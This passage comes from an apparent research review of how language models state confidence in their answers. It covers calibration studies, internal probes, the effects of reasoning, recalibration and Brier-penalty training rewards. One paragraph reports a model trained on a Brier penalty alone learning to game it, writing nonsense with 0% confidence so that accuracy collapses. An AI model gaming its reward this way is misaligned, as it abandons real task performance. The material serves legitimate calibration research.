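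For most pairs of answers the two distributions were nearly the same, and Seo, Lim and Kim conclude that stated confidence is almost independent of the answer. But even a perfect judge would show some of this similarity, because three of the six pairs of options in a four-option question contain two wrong answers, which should both get low confidence. Small models also tend to rate everything highly, which leaves little room for confidence to vary with the answer. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters gave near-maximum confidence over 90% of the time when asked simply for a percentage.

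Seo, Lim and Kim's masking test avoids the problem of comparing two wrong answers. When they replaced the answer with meaningless padding, untrained models still tended to give high ratings. Stated confidence was also nearly useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.56 across three models and three datasets.

Gemma 3 27B behaved differently in an earlier test. When Kumaran and colleagues disguised its answers, its confidence fell to the lowest level. They altered activations rather than text, so the tests are not equivalent, but a larger model may also make more use of the answer.

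Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, found that the confidence of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters depends on the answer, but only slightly on whether it is right. They inserted an answer where the model would normally write its guess, so that the model added only the probability. The dataset's reference answer got 0.056 more confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, than a plausible wrong answer another model had given to the same question. In 46% of pairs the two got equal confidence, and in 22% the wrong answer got more. An answer of the wrong kind, taken from another question, got 0.183 on average, so the models could detect an answer that made no sense.

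How a correct answer was written affected the models' confidence about twice as much as whether an answer was correct or plausibly wrong. TriviaQA lists several accepted forms of each answer, and models gave the reference form 0.114 more confidence than the first alternative. The reference form was also closer to what the models would have written, matching their own correct answers 77% of the time, compared with 18% for the alternative. When a model had got a question wrong, it gave its own wrong answer 0.044 more confidence than another model's wrong answer, and about the same confidence as the reference answer.

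These results suggest that the rating depends on how closely an answer matches what the model would write, so a right answer in an unfamiliar form can be rated lower than the model's own mistake. This would also explain why Gemma 3 27B accepted its own wrong answers more often than plausible wrong answers written by GPT-4o.

*Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) contains a more extreme example. The researchers took questions that Qwen2.5-3B had answered wrongly and replaced its answer with something else. They then measured how much this changed the model's preference for high confidence ratings (70 to 99) over low ones (0 to 30), using its raw scores before it converts them to probabilities. In the example, the question is about Henry Feilden's occupation, and the model had answered "architect".

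| Replacement | Example | Average shift towards low ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | politician | 8.50 |
| Another form of the correct answer | political leader | 8.24 |
| Plausible wrong answer | priest | 7.71 |
| Unrelated phrase of similar length | board game | 8.68 |

Replacing the model's original answer with the correct one lowered its confidence about as much as replacing it with "board game" did. The rating here depended heavily on whether the answer was the model's original one and hardly at all on whether it was right, which contradicts the idea that models ignore the answer when rating their confidence.

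Zhao and colleagues were looking for the source of overconfidence, so they used only cases where inserting the truth had sharply lowered the model's confidence. They excluded the cases where the truth had raised it, and those relied on different parts of the network. The table therefore describes one way confidence goes wrong, but it can't show how often that happens.

### Who gave the answer, and how someone asks

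Models also express more confidence in an answer that appears to be their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed each of a question's four options either in the model's turn of a chat or in the user's message, then asked the model how confident it was in that option. Across six open models, stated percentages were 18 points higher on average when the answer was in the model's turn. Ratings given in words, such as "somewhat high", and then converted to numbers were 27 points higher. For GPT-5.2, the increases were 11 points for percentages and 22 for ratings in words.

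Only one option can be right, so the four confidences should add up to 100%. With the options in the model's turn, the average total was between about 198% and 315%, depending on how the researchers asked. With the options in the user's message, it was still between 135% and 243%. If the model had been flattering the user, the totals would have been higher for the options in the user's message.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model treats an answer it gave as one it must have had grounds for. That would be sensible if the model had chosen the answer, but here it had not, and each option was as likely to be right in one position as in the other. The difference in stated confidence between the two positions is therefore clear evidence that something besides an assessment of the answer affects it.

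The form of the reply can matter even more. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) put a model in situations that called for uncertainty and recorded how often it wrongly expressed certainty. It did so in 14% of cases when it replied in words, 27% when it could abstain, and 80% when it had to give a number. On the numerical scale it chose 5, meaning certain, in nearly every situation, though it could evidently express doubt about some of the same situations in words.

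*Calibration Is Not Enough* asked models for a "probability", a "confidence" or a "certainty" on scales up to 1, 10 or 100. Larger models gave steadier ratings across these requests, so some of the sensitivity found in small models may not apply to the leading ones. GPT-5.2's preference for its own answers shows that greater size has not removed all of this sensitivity.

### How the prompt changes the comparison with token confidence

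Token confidence depends on wording too, so it is not a fully objective alternative to stated confidence. The probability of "Paris" differs between a bare question and an instruction to give a short guess. A chat model answering a bare question may well begin with a full sentence, so "Paris" can get a low probability as the opening word even if the model's confidence in the fact is high.

Kim and Kang measured how much this affects comparisons of the two signals. They kept each model's answer, stated confidence and grade fixed, and changed only the text that preceded the answer when they read the answer's token probability. That text was either the bare question or the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which asked for the model's best guess and the probability that it was correct.

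When the prompt contained only the question, the expected calibration errors of stated and token confidence differed by an average of 0.304 across five models and four datasets. Changing the prompt shifted that difference by an average of 0.287. In 8 of the 20 model-dataset pairs, the change clearly reversed which signal was better calibrated.

The prompt also changed how well token confidence ranked correct answers above incorrect ones. Its average AUROC was 0.568 with the bare question and 0.757 with the original prompt, compared with 0.702 for stated confidence in both cases. A researcher would therefore favour stated confidence after testing with the bare question, but token probabilities after testing with the original prompt. The instruction to give only a short answer produced most of the change, even when it did not mention confidence.

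Average token confidence changed even more, from 0.149 to 0.732. It was mostly too low with the bare question and always too high with the original prompt, so the number of correct answers largely determined which version had the lower ECE.

This is a serious problem for comparisons that use free-form answers, but less so for Kumaran's first experiments, which used multiple-choice questions. When Kim and Kang switched to multiple choice, changing the prompt moved the difference in AUROC by an average of only 0.043 and never changed which signal was better.

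Kim and Kang's results also suggest that stated confidence is sometimes informative. Their AUROC of 0.702 is far better than the 0.50 to 0.56 that Seo, Lim and Kim found in models of about the same size. Part of the difference may be because Kim and Kang asked for the answer and a probability together, while Seo, Lim and Kim used letter grades and single digits.

### Separate directions inside the model

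Stated confidence could also be a poor guide because the model represents its accuracy differently from the confidence it will state. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, tested this on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They trained one probe to predict how often the model would answer a question correctly in 50 attempts, and another to predict the confidence it would state.

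Each probe picks out a direction in the space of activations. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine between the probes' directions was below 0.04 in every layer. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would also have a cosine near 0, so this result means that the probes found no shared direction, not that the model actively separates the two.

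A second method computed one direction from the difference in average activations between high and low confidence, and another from the difference between high and low accuracy. The cosine between the two directions reached +0.26 when the model only had to rate its confidence, but fell as low as −0.63 when a single prompt asked it to rate its confidence and solve the problem. The relation between the two directions therefore depends on the task.

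Miao and Ungar then used the accuracy probe to choose a target for each question and steered the model's stated confidence towards it. On mathematics problems, the ECE fell from 35.1 to 3.3 percentage points for Mistral, from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen and from 14.9 to 3.7 for Llama. They conclude that the models contain the necessary information but their stated confidence doesn't reflect it.

The experiment shows that the activations contain useful information about accuracy, and that steering can make stated confidence match it. But the researchers supplied the connection between the two. Their probe also used activations from before the model had answered, so much of what it detected may have been the difficulty of the question. Seo, Lee and Yeo had shown how much a predictor can achieve from difficulty alone. Good calibration after steering is therefore not evidence that the model had assessed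 its answer and then misreported the result.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar separation by tracing which parts of Qwen2.5-3B raise its stated confidence in wrong answers and which retrieve facts. The two tasks shared only three of their ten most important components. The components that raised confidence were largely the same across three sets of questions, as expected if the model has a general habit of giving high ratings.

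### When a user pushes back

A user's reply can change a model's answer, its confidence, or both, so conversation offers another way to separate the signals. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) put 200 trivia questions to Qwen2.5-7B, then sent one of several follow-up messages. When the message contained the right answer, the model's accuracy rose from 59.5% to 84.5%, but its stated confidence fell by an average of 15 points. When Tran merely asked again, accuracy fell slightly and stated confidence dropped by 10 points, while token confidence rose by 14.

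The table shows how well each signal separated right answers from wrong ones, before and after the user argued for a wrong answer. Tran trained the probe on the first answers and did not retrain it.

| Signal | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.564 | 0.729 |
| Token confidence | 0.852 | 0.630 |
| Probe | 0.848 | 0.649 |
| P(True) | 0.852 | 0.862 |

Token confidence probably became less informative because a model can easily repeat a wrong answer that is already in the conversation. The probe had learned to predict correctness, but its score rose after the user asked again, even on answers that stayed wrong. On this model, the score seemed to depend on which answer the model was keeping, much as stated confidence depended on commitment to an answer in Kumaran's experiments.

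Most of these tests were exploratory, and the details vary between models. Stated confidence fell after every kind of reply only in Qwen2.5-7B. On questions left out of the probe's training, the rise in the probe's estimate on persistent errors held up clearly only for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B. The disagreement between the signals was more consistent across models.

### Evaluating an answer and reporting something else

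The first and last rows of Tran's table help reconcile these findings with the evidence that models evaluate their answers. Before any pushback, Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence was barely better than chance at identifying its right answers. But when the model had to label the same answers "true" or "false", the probability it gave to "true" identified the right ones with an AUROC of 0.852. The model had information about which answers were right, and this affected its true-or-false replies but hardly affected its stated confidence.

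Such information could get lost at several points. The model's assessment may be biased towards its own answer. The assessment may be sound but have little effect on a rating that is nearly always 90 or 100. Or the model may combine the assessment with something else, such as its readiness to commit to an answer. Misunderstanding the question is a less likely cause. Kumaran and colleagues explicitly told models in an earlier study of abstention to rate how likely the answer was to be correct, and stated confidence was still a poor guide to correctness.

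A model might base a high P(True) on the same probabilities that produced the answer, rather than on a separate evaluation. But the best evidence that Gemma 3 27B evaluates its answers came from which ones it rejected. That evidence did not depend on the model's stated confidence being accurate, because a model can reject many of its wrong answers and still rate others highly.

A poor rating is therefore weak evidence that a model has not evaluated its answer. The swapped answers are more informative because they show that ratings respond to plausibility, as the answer-evaluation view predicts, and also to spelling and apparent authorship, which do not affect whether an answer is right.

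A researcher could test whether a rating reports commitment or a mistaken estimate of correctness by telling the model, before asking for the rating, that a wrong answer would do serious harm. This gives the model good reason to be less willing to commit to its answer, but does not make the answer less likely to be right. The rating should therefore fall if it reports commitment and stay the same if it estimates correctness.

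## Whether written reasoning improves calibration, and how

Many of the models whose stated confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones had not reasoned in writing before rating their answers. Written reasoning could help by giving a model something to base its rating on. For example, a model that has compared two candidate answers and found no way to choose between them has good grounds for stating 50% confidence.

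Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models, each with about 32 billion parameters, with ordinary models from the same families on six sets of questions. The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons. On TriviaQA, for example, R1-Distill-Qwen had an ECE of 0.042, while Qwen2.5-Instruct, which comes from the same base model, had 0.129. The two got almost the same share of questions right (72.7% and 71.8%), so higher accuracy can't explain the difference.

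The count of 33 is slightly unreliable because two of the six models, QwQ and Qwen3 with reasoning switched on, have identical figures on all six datasets in the preprint, which is probably a copying mistake. These two models account for 12 of the 36 comparisons. The advantage is still clear without them, since the other four models did better on both Brier score and AUROC in 21 of 24 comparisons, or 20 of 24 if ECE has to improve too.

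The kind of improvement depends on how the model states its confidence. The table compares the same two Qwen models on TriviaQA when they chose from the ten levels that pair a phrase with a range, chose a phrase alone, or wrote a number.

| Form of confidence | ECE, Qwen2.5-Instruct | ECE, R1-Distill-Qwen | AUROC, Qwen2.5-Instruct | AUROC, R1-Distill-Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase and range | 0.129 | 0.042 | 0.769 | 0.782 |
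| Phrase only | 0.099 | 0.059 | 0.756 | 0.762 |
| Number only | 0.195 | 0.184 | 0.735 | 0.806 |

When confidence was expressed in phrases, the reasoning model was much better calibrated but hardly better at ranking its answers. With bare numbers, it was much better at ranking them but hardly better calibrated. The headline ECE of 0.042 is therefore due partly to the ten-level scale and partly to the reasoning.

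Qwen3 allows a cleaner comparison because the same network can run with reasoning on or off. When it chose a phrase alone, its ECE on TriviaQA was 0.079 with reasoning and 0.169 without, and its AUROC was 0.778 compared with 0.673. Its accuracy was only about 2.5 points higher with reasoning.

### Why agreement among samples can give a different result

Nakkiran and colleagues found that written reasoning worsened the calibration of base models. They measured agreement among samples rather than stated confidence, so their finding doesn't contradict these results.

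Suppose a model attempts each of many problems ten times. On every problem, six attempts reach the right answer and the other four each contain a different mistake. The most common answer is always right, but its sampling confidence is only 60%, so the model looks 40 points underconfident. If the model can detect most of its mistakes, it can state 95% confidence after a solution that seems sound and 20% after one that seems faulty. Its stated confidence could then be well calibrated on the same responses.

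The choice of signal only partly explains why results differ. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images. Reasoning improved the calibration of sampling confidence in all 16 pairs of model and dataset, but worsened the calibration of token confidence in most of them. One possible reason for the conflict with the base-model result is that post-trained models usually start out overconfident. Reasoning that makes their answers more varied, or more often right, would then bring the agreement among them closer to their accuracy.

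Reasoning also makes a model's wrong answers agree more often, so disagreement between its answers becomes a weaker warning of error. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in two sizes of Qwen3 and measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem are identical. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, reasoning raised this chance from 38% to 51% for the smaller model, and it rose in all ten combinations of model and dataset. When the comparison was limited to problems on which both modes made mistakes, it still rose in all nine combinations that had enough such problems, so the result isn't due only to reasoning leaving the harder problems unsolved.

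The same reasoning led to a 2.7-fold drop in the share of problems that the model usually got wrong. A user who relies on agreement among answers will therefore see fewer errors from a reasoning model, but the answers will agree on a larger share of those errors.

### Overconfidence that remains

A reasoning model can be better calibrated than its ordinary counterpart and still be badly overconfident. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini on five sets of questions. The models often stated more than 85% confidence in wrong answers. Across the datasets, the correlation between accuracy and ECE was −0.69 for Claude and close to −1 for the other three. One would expect a correlation near −1 if a model's confidence stayed about the same however hard the questions were. The study didn't compare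 these models with ordinary ones, so it doesn't conflict with the 33 out of 36 result.

Mei and colleagues also varied how long Claude and o3-mini reasoned. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, moving from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered ECE by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose only slightly, ECE rose by more, and the models became more confident in their wrong answers. SimpleQA asks for obscure facts, and extra reasoning can't supply a fact the model never learned. Confidence may have gone up because the models produced more arguments for their guesses.

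Some newer models have the same problem. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compared the confidence of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 before and after they solved a problem. The two confidence scores estimate different things, and *CALIBER* (2026) proposes training them towards different targets. Confidence after solving was often better, but on logic problems reasoning worsened both Claude's calibration (ECE rose from 0.341 to 0.472) and how well its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC fell from 0.767 to 0.695).

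A possible remedy is to have the model criticise its reasoning after it answers. Mei and colleagues gave each model its earlier reasoning and answer in a new session and asked it to rate its confidence again, without letting it change the answer. In their example, a model had dated a work by the sculptor Richard Serra to 1961 instead of 1969, with 75% confidence. On the second pass, it wrote that the reasoning relied on "inexact biographical guesses" and lowered its confidence to 20%.

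This helped o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident. A neutrally worded request slightly raised the average ECE, whereas a request to find flaws lowered it, most of all on SimpleQA.

The improvement is weak evidence that the models assessed their reasoning, because asking them to find flaws might simply lower every rating. Mei and colleagues did not measure discrimination, which would have helped distinguish the two possibilities.

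### Which part of the reasoning matters

Yoon and colleagues narrowed down the source of the improvement by editing the reasoning. They first cut it off at different points and asked for an answer and a confidence level. In one example, R1-Distill-Qwen was asked to name the Athenian reformer who set up the Council of 500. Its answer was Cleisthenes at every point, but its confidence rose after the reasoning mentioned his reforms, fell after Pericles came up as an alternative, and rose again after Pericles was ruled out. Across two sets of factual questions, the reasoning models' calibration mostly improved steadily as more of the reasoning was included. The non-reasoning models showed no such trend, and some got worse.

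The researchers then had GPT-4.1 rewrite R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning and asked R1-Distill-Qwen for its answer and confidence again. One version left out hedges such as "I think" and "maybe". Another left out the alternatives, second thoughts and backtracking, and kept only what supported the final answer. The table gives the results on TriviaQA.

| Reasoning the model saw | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
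|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.727 | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without the part about its own confidence | 0.722 | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Without hedges | 0.726 | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.731 | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| No reasoning | 0.697 | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Removing the hedges made the model overconfident but improved its ranking of right answers above wrong ones (AUROC). Hedges evidently lower the model's confidence, but it can separate right answers from wrong ones without them. This is evidence against the simplest surface account, in which a model bases its confidence on words like "maybe". The rise in AUROC calls for some caution, because GPT-4.1 could probably answer many of the questions itself, and this may have affected its rewording. In a published example about a Danish order of chivalry, it changed "might be one of them" to "is one of them", and the correct answer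 was Denmark.

Removing the alternatives worsened calibration more. It raised the ECE to 0.161, slightly worse than with no reasoning, although the answers were as accurate as before. Reasoning that argues for only one answer seems to make the model overconfident in it, as it might a person.

That fits the view that confidence responds to reasons, since a rival answer is a reason for doubt. But removing the alternatives also made the reasoning much shorter and took out most of the hedges, so several surface features changed too. A model could also lower its confidence for every alternative it sees without judging whether any is plausible. Inserting a faulty step would be a better test, but Yoon and colleagues did not try it.

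They did show that the benefit doesn't require special training. Given three examples of R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning, the ordinary model GLM-4 reasoned similarly. Its ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029, and its AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796.

### What another reader can recover

If a model's confidence comes from the alternatives in its reasoning, another reader of that reasoning should reach a similar confidence. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, tested this on 270 questions with R1-Distill-Qwen, the model Yoon and colleagues used in their edits.

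The first experiment varied the amount of reasoning. The AUROC of the model's stated confidence was 0.56 with no reasoning and about 0.80 with a few hundred tokens. On factual questions, about 200 tokens raised the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84 while accuracy rose only from 51% to 53%, so the reasoning improved the model's confidence estimates much more than its answers.

Podolak and Verma then gave the reasoning, without the final answer or the stated confidence, to a separate model, GPT-4o-mini. It listed every candidate answer in the text and predicted which one R1-Distill-Qwen would choose. GPT-4o-mini's uncertainty was low if it gave, for example, "Cambridge" 90% and "London" 10%, and high if it gave the candidates similar probabilities. With the longest reasoning, this uncertainty identified wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.841, compared with 0.851 for R1-Distill-Qwen's own stated confidence.

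The reader matched the model's performance, but the rank correlation between their ratings was only 0.57. They often disagreed about which answers were doubtful, so the model may have used information that the reader missed. R1-Distill-Qwen had also been prompted to keep reassessing its confidence as it reasoned, so its reasoning included remarks such as "I'm pretty confident about that", which any reader could pick up.

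Podolak and Verma's evidence supports the claim that this model can't *state* its uncertainty well without reasoning. It doesn't establish their broader conclusion, that the model has no directly accessible sense of its uncertainty and has to write out alternatives to discover it. Information about correctness can exist before a model reasons. Sarfati and colleagues found that probes at the end of the prompt had an AUROC of about 0.76 in the 8-billion-parameter forecasting model.

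The reader experiment supports a position between the two sides of the dispute about reasons and surface patterns. GPT-4o-mini did not need access to the model's activations, which counts against a large role for privileged knowledge once the reasoning is written out. But it did have to follow how the reasoning treated each candidate, which takes more than counting hedges.

### Length as a signal

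A much cruder method, which measures only the length of the reasoning, can also predict fairly well whether an answer is right. Devic and colleagues treated shorter reasoning as a sign of a right answer. According to Althoubi, who retested the idea, they got AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.79 for reasoning models and 0.56 to 0.60 for base models, and attributed the difference to reasoning training.

Althoubi reproduced their numbers on multiple-choice questions but disagrees about the cause. On open-ended mathematics, length predicted correctness equally well with Qwen3's reasoning on or off, and the best result in the study came from a model with no reasoning training. It seems more likely that hard problems take more writing, in which case length mostly measures difficulty. Length can be found by counting tokens, so its predictive power is not evidence that a model has assessed its answer.

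However, models don't seem to base their stated confidence on length alone. If they did, and took long reasoning as a bad sign, making them reason for longer should lower their confidence. In Mei and colleagues' tests, more effort made them more confident in their wrong answers. Yoon and colleagues also made models keep reasoning after they would have stopped, by adding the word "Wait", and this did not reliably improve calibration.

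Activations also contain information about errors that reasoning length doesn't capture. In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) measured how far a model's activations at the end of its reasoning pointed towards words of doubt and away from words of certainty. They multiplied this by the average spread of the model's next-token probabilities during the reasoning. Across three reasoning models and four benchmarks, the score predicted errors better than established methods, including in comparisons that controlled for length. Pushing the activations in the same directions made models hesitate over easy questions, so the directions affect behaviour. They could still represent only a general tone of doubt, picked up from the hedges in the model's own reasoning.

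### Taking away the evidence

The most direct test of whether confidence responds to reasons is to change the evidence and see whether the confidence changes. Sarfati and colleagues did this with their forecasting model, whose prompts contain news articles about each question. For 354 questions, they removed one article at a time and compared the new forecast and reasoning with the originals.

Removing an article moved the stated probability by more than five percentage points in 460 of 1,303 cases. In 107 of those (23%), the written reasoning changed no more than it normally would between two runs of the same prompt. Overall, the rank correlation between the size of the forecast change and the size of the reasoning change was only 0.22.

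The 460 shifts are evidence that the model responds to what it reads and doesn't rely only on the subject of the question. The 107 cases suggest that its written reasoning is an incomplete record of that response. Both counts are rough, because each forecast was the average of three responses, so some shifts of five points may be chance, and because the researchers measured changes in the reasoning by overlap in words and characters, which could miss a small but decisive edit such as "likely" becoming "unlikely".

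A probe on the activations followed the forecasts more closely than the written reasoning did. When the reasoning hadn't changed, the probe moved in the same direction as the forecast 78.5% of the time. The probe was also better calibrated than the stated probability, and the gap was larger in two general-purpose models. The expected calibration error was 0.054 for the probe against 0.287 for the stated probability in GLM-4.7-Flash, and 0.102 against 0.255 in GLM-4.5-Air.

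The probes' better calibration is less impressive than their tracking, because only the probes used thousands of marked answers. On competition mathematics, when a model's stated confidence was also corrected using marked answers, its ECE was slightly better than the probe's (0.125 against 0.143).

A model can also respond to evidence without weighing it well. Sarfati and colleagues added a misleading article, written by another model, to each of 489 prompts. The forecaster adopted the false evidence and openly cited it in 81.2% of cases, mentioned but resisted it in 14.7%, and adopted it without mentioning it in only 2.5%. A fairly shallow rule, such as preferring whatever answer appears in an article, could produce much of this behaviour. The rule would work well on real questions, where the forecaster was right about 90% of the time when an article contained the answer and about 30% of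 the time when none did.

The forecaster's confidence also depended little on its written reasoning. When the researchers made a larger, 32-billion-parameter version answer without reasoning first, its average confidence on each question was nearly the same as after reasoning (a rank correlation of 0.90), and it gave the same answer on 67% of questions. R1-Distill-Qwen, by contrast, could hardly rate its answers until it had reasoned. The most likely explanation is that the articles in the forecaster's prompt already contained the competing possibilities, while R1-Distill-Qwen had to recall them by writing them down.

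## How confidence is corrected and trained

Sarfati and colleagues adjusted a model's stated confidence on competition mathematics using answers marked right or wrong. This alone made it slightly better calibrated than a probe. This kind of adjustment, called *recalibration*, changes the reported number but not the model. Other methods change the prompt, combine several answers or train the model. Some of these can also improve discrimination, which recalibration cannot do.

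### Recalibration

A recalibration method fits a curve that converts each raw confidence into a corrected one, using answers that someone has already marked right or wrong. The two simplest methods work on the log-odds of the confidence, *z* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below it. If σ is the function that turns log-odds back into a probability, the corrected confidence *p*′ is

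$$\text{temperature scaling: } p' = \sigma(z/T) \qquad\qquad \text{Platt scaling: } p' = \sigma(az + b)$$

Temperature scaling fits one number, *T*. A *T* above 1 pulls every confidence towards 50%, and a *T* below 1 pushes it towards 0% or 100%. When a model chooses among several options, the method divides each option's raw score by *T*, so the highest-scoring option stays the same. Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that this was the simplest method and often the most effective for the neural networks of the time. Platt scaling adds a second number, *b*, which can shift all the confidences up or down.

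Platt scaling with *a* = 1.45 and *b* = −2.08 corrects model C from the first section by changing its 95% confidence to 90% and its 70% to 30%. This removes all of its calibration error but leaves its AUROC at 0.81, because the order of the two groups hasn't changed.

Temperature scaling can't fix this, because dividing log-odds by a positive number never moves a confidence from above 50% to below it. For model C, the *T* that minimizes log loss is about 2. It gives confidences of 81% and 60%, which lowers the ECE only from 0.225 to 0.20.

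*Isotonic regression* doesn't assume a particular curve. Nixon and colleagues describe it as finding the step-shaped function *f* that never decreases and minimizes the total squared error, $\sum_i (f(p_i) - y_i)^2$. For model C, the steps are the two groups' accuracies, 30% and 90%. If the 70% group had been right more often than the 95% group, the method would have merged them and given both the same value. Merging creates ties, which can lose some of the ranking. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) compares isotonic regression to binning in which the data determine the edges of the bins. Because the method is so flexible, the steps may fit chance variation when few answers have been marked.

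A correction method that is too inflexible can fail on language models. Zhang and colleagues tried to correct the token confidence of LLaMA-2-7B when it classified the sentiment of film reviews after seeing one example. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE only from 0.223 to 0.197. Scaling-binning, which fits a curve and then replaces the values in each bin with their average, reduced it to 0.007. As with model A, such a low ECE doesn't guarantee that the corrected confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones.

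None of these methods uses the question or the answer. Two answers with a raw confidence of 95% get the same corrected confidence, even if one is sensible and the other absurd. Recalibration therefore works without modelling reasons, as long as the relation between raw confidence and accuracy is stable. If someone fits model C's curve on history questions and then uses it for chemistry, where the 95% group is right only half the time, the curve will still give 90%. Fitting it again requires marked chemistry answers, though perhaps not many. Xiao and colleagues repaired most of their predictor's calibration on trivia with 5% of the trivia data.

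### Better prompts and more samples

Prompting needs no marked answers, but it often improves calibration only slightly. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, took a model trained by reinforcement learning to answer correctly and told it to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence. On HotpotQA, the ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the average response grew from 92 tokens to 224.

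Estimating confidence by sampling answers also requires no marked answers, but it takes more compute as the number of sampled answers grows. A variant that takes less compute keeps one answer and samples several analyses of it. When Damani and colleagues averaged the confidences from these analyses, the Brier score improved only modestly, because the model tended to state much the same confidence each time.

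### Why a reward for correct answers is not enough

Reinforcement learning usually gives a model one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, whatever confidence it states. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the model earns 0.6 points on average whether it claims 60% or 100% confidence, so training gives it no incentive to state its confidence accurately.

Damani and colleagues subtract a Brier penalty from this reward:

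$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

As before, *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The expected reward is now

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2$$

The slope of the expected reward with respect to the stated confidence *q* is 2(*p* − *q*), where *p* is the model's chance of being right. The expected reward therefore rises as *q* increases to *p*, then falls. If the model has a 60% chance of being right, its expected reward is 0.36 when it states 60% confidence and 0.20 when it states 100%.

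Substituting *q* = *p* gives an expected reward of *p*². This increases with *p*, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Without the separate point for correctness, the expected reward for a truthful confidence would be −*p*(1 − *p*), which is highest when the answer is certain to be right or certain to be wrong. A model unsure of the answer could then avoid any penalty by writing nonsense and stating 0% confidence.

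Models do learn this trick, though not always. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 3B with the Brier penalty alone, after which it answered fewer than one question in 1,000 correctly on all four of their datasets. They also tried keeping the point for correctness but doubling the penalty. The expected reward for a truthful confidence is then *p*(2*p* − 1), which is negative below 50%, so the model should give up on questions it would probably get wrong. On a version of HotpotQA, accuracy fell from 21.0% to 9.6% on the hardest questions and from 62.7% to 53.0% on the easiest. Accuracy collapsed completely on one mathematics dataset but hardly changed on another.

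A logarithmic penalty has the same flaw at any weight because it has no upper limit, so Damani and colleagues require a bounded penalty. In practice, keeping the stated confidence a set distance from 0% and 100% also solves the problem if the penalty is small enough.

### What a Brier reward achieves

Damani and colleagues tested their reward on Qwen2.5-7B with 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each question came with eight paragraphs. For some questions, they had removed one or both of the two paragraphs needed for the answer, so that low confidence was appropriate. The model reasoned, answered, analysed its uncertainty and stated its confidence as a number. The last column of the table is an average over six datasets not used in training.

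| Source of confidence | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | ECE, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, stated | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only, stated | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Same model, token confidence | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Same model, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| Reward with Brier penalty, stated | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

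The model rewarded only for correctness got 37% of the questions wrong and had an ECE of 0.37, so its stated confidence must have been nearly 100% almost every time. The Brier penalty removed nearly all of this calibration error and lowered accuracy by about one point. Most of the gain came from the reward rather than the written analysis, since the model trained with the penalty had an ECE of only 0.09 when researchers told it to skip the analysis. Those responses averaged 113 tokens.

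The token confidence of the model trained only for correctness had the highest AUROC in the table, although its ECE was very poor. A Platt curve fitted to it would have kept that ranking and probably removed most of the calibration error. The main comparison omits this method, which needs much less compute, but includes a separate classifier, a second copy of Qwen trained on marked answers. On HotpotQA, the classifier came close to the model trained with the Brier reward. On mathematics, the two had the same ECE of 0.10, and the classifier ranked answers better (AUROC 0.78 against 0.67). However, using the classifier means running a second large model, whereas the model trained with the Brier reward outputs its own confidence.

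### Scoring answers against a threshold

For many users, knowing whether to trust an answer matters more than knowing an exact probability. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in a test's instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points.

At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2 here, which doesn't match its formula.) A model with probability *p* of being right expects

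$$p - 3(1-p) = 4p - 3$$

points if it answers, which is positive only when *p* is above 75%. At 80% confidence it gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and at 70% it loses 0.2. A threshold of 50% makes the penalty 1 point, as on AA-Omniscience, and a threshold of 90% makes it 9. Ordinary grading corresponds to a threshold of zero, where guessing always pays.

Kalai and colleagues want developers to build this rule into the tests they already compete on, such as the programming test SWE-bench, because another specialised hallucination test would do little to change incentives. They also insist on stating the threshold. If it is hidden, a model that often abstains and one that rarely does can each score best under different penalties, but if it is stated, a single model can adapt to all of them. An examiner can then check whether the model answers and abstains at the right times without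 asking it for a confidence number. This still doesn't fully test discrimination, because Model A, with 60% confidence in everything, would be right to answer every question at a threshold of 50% and none at 75%.

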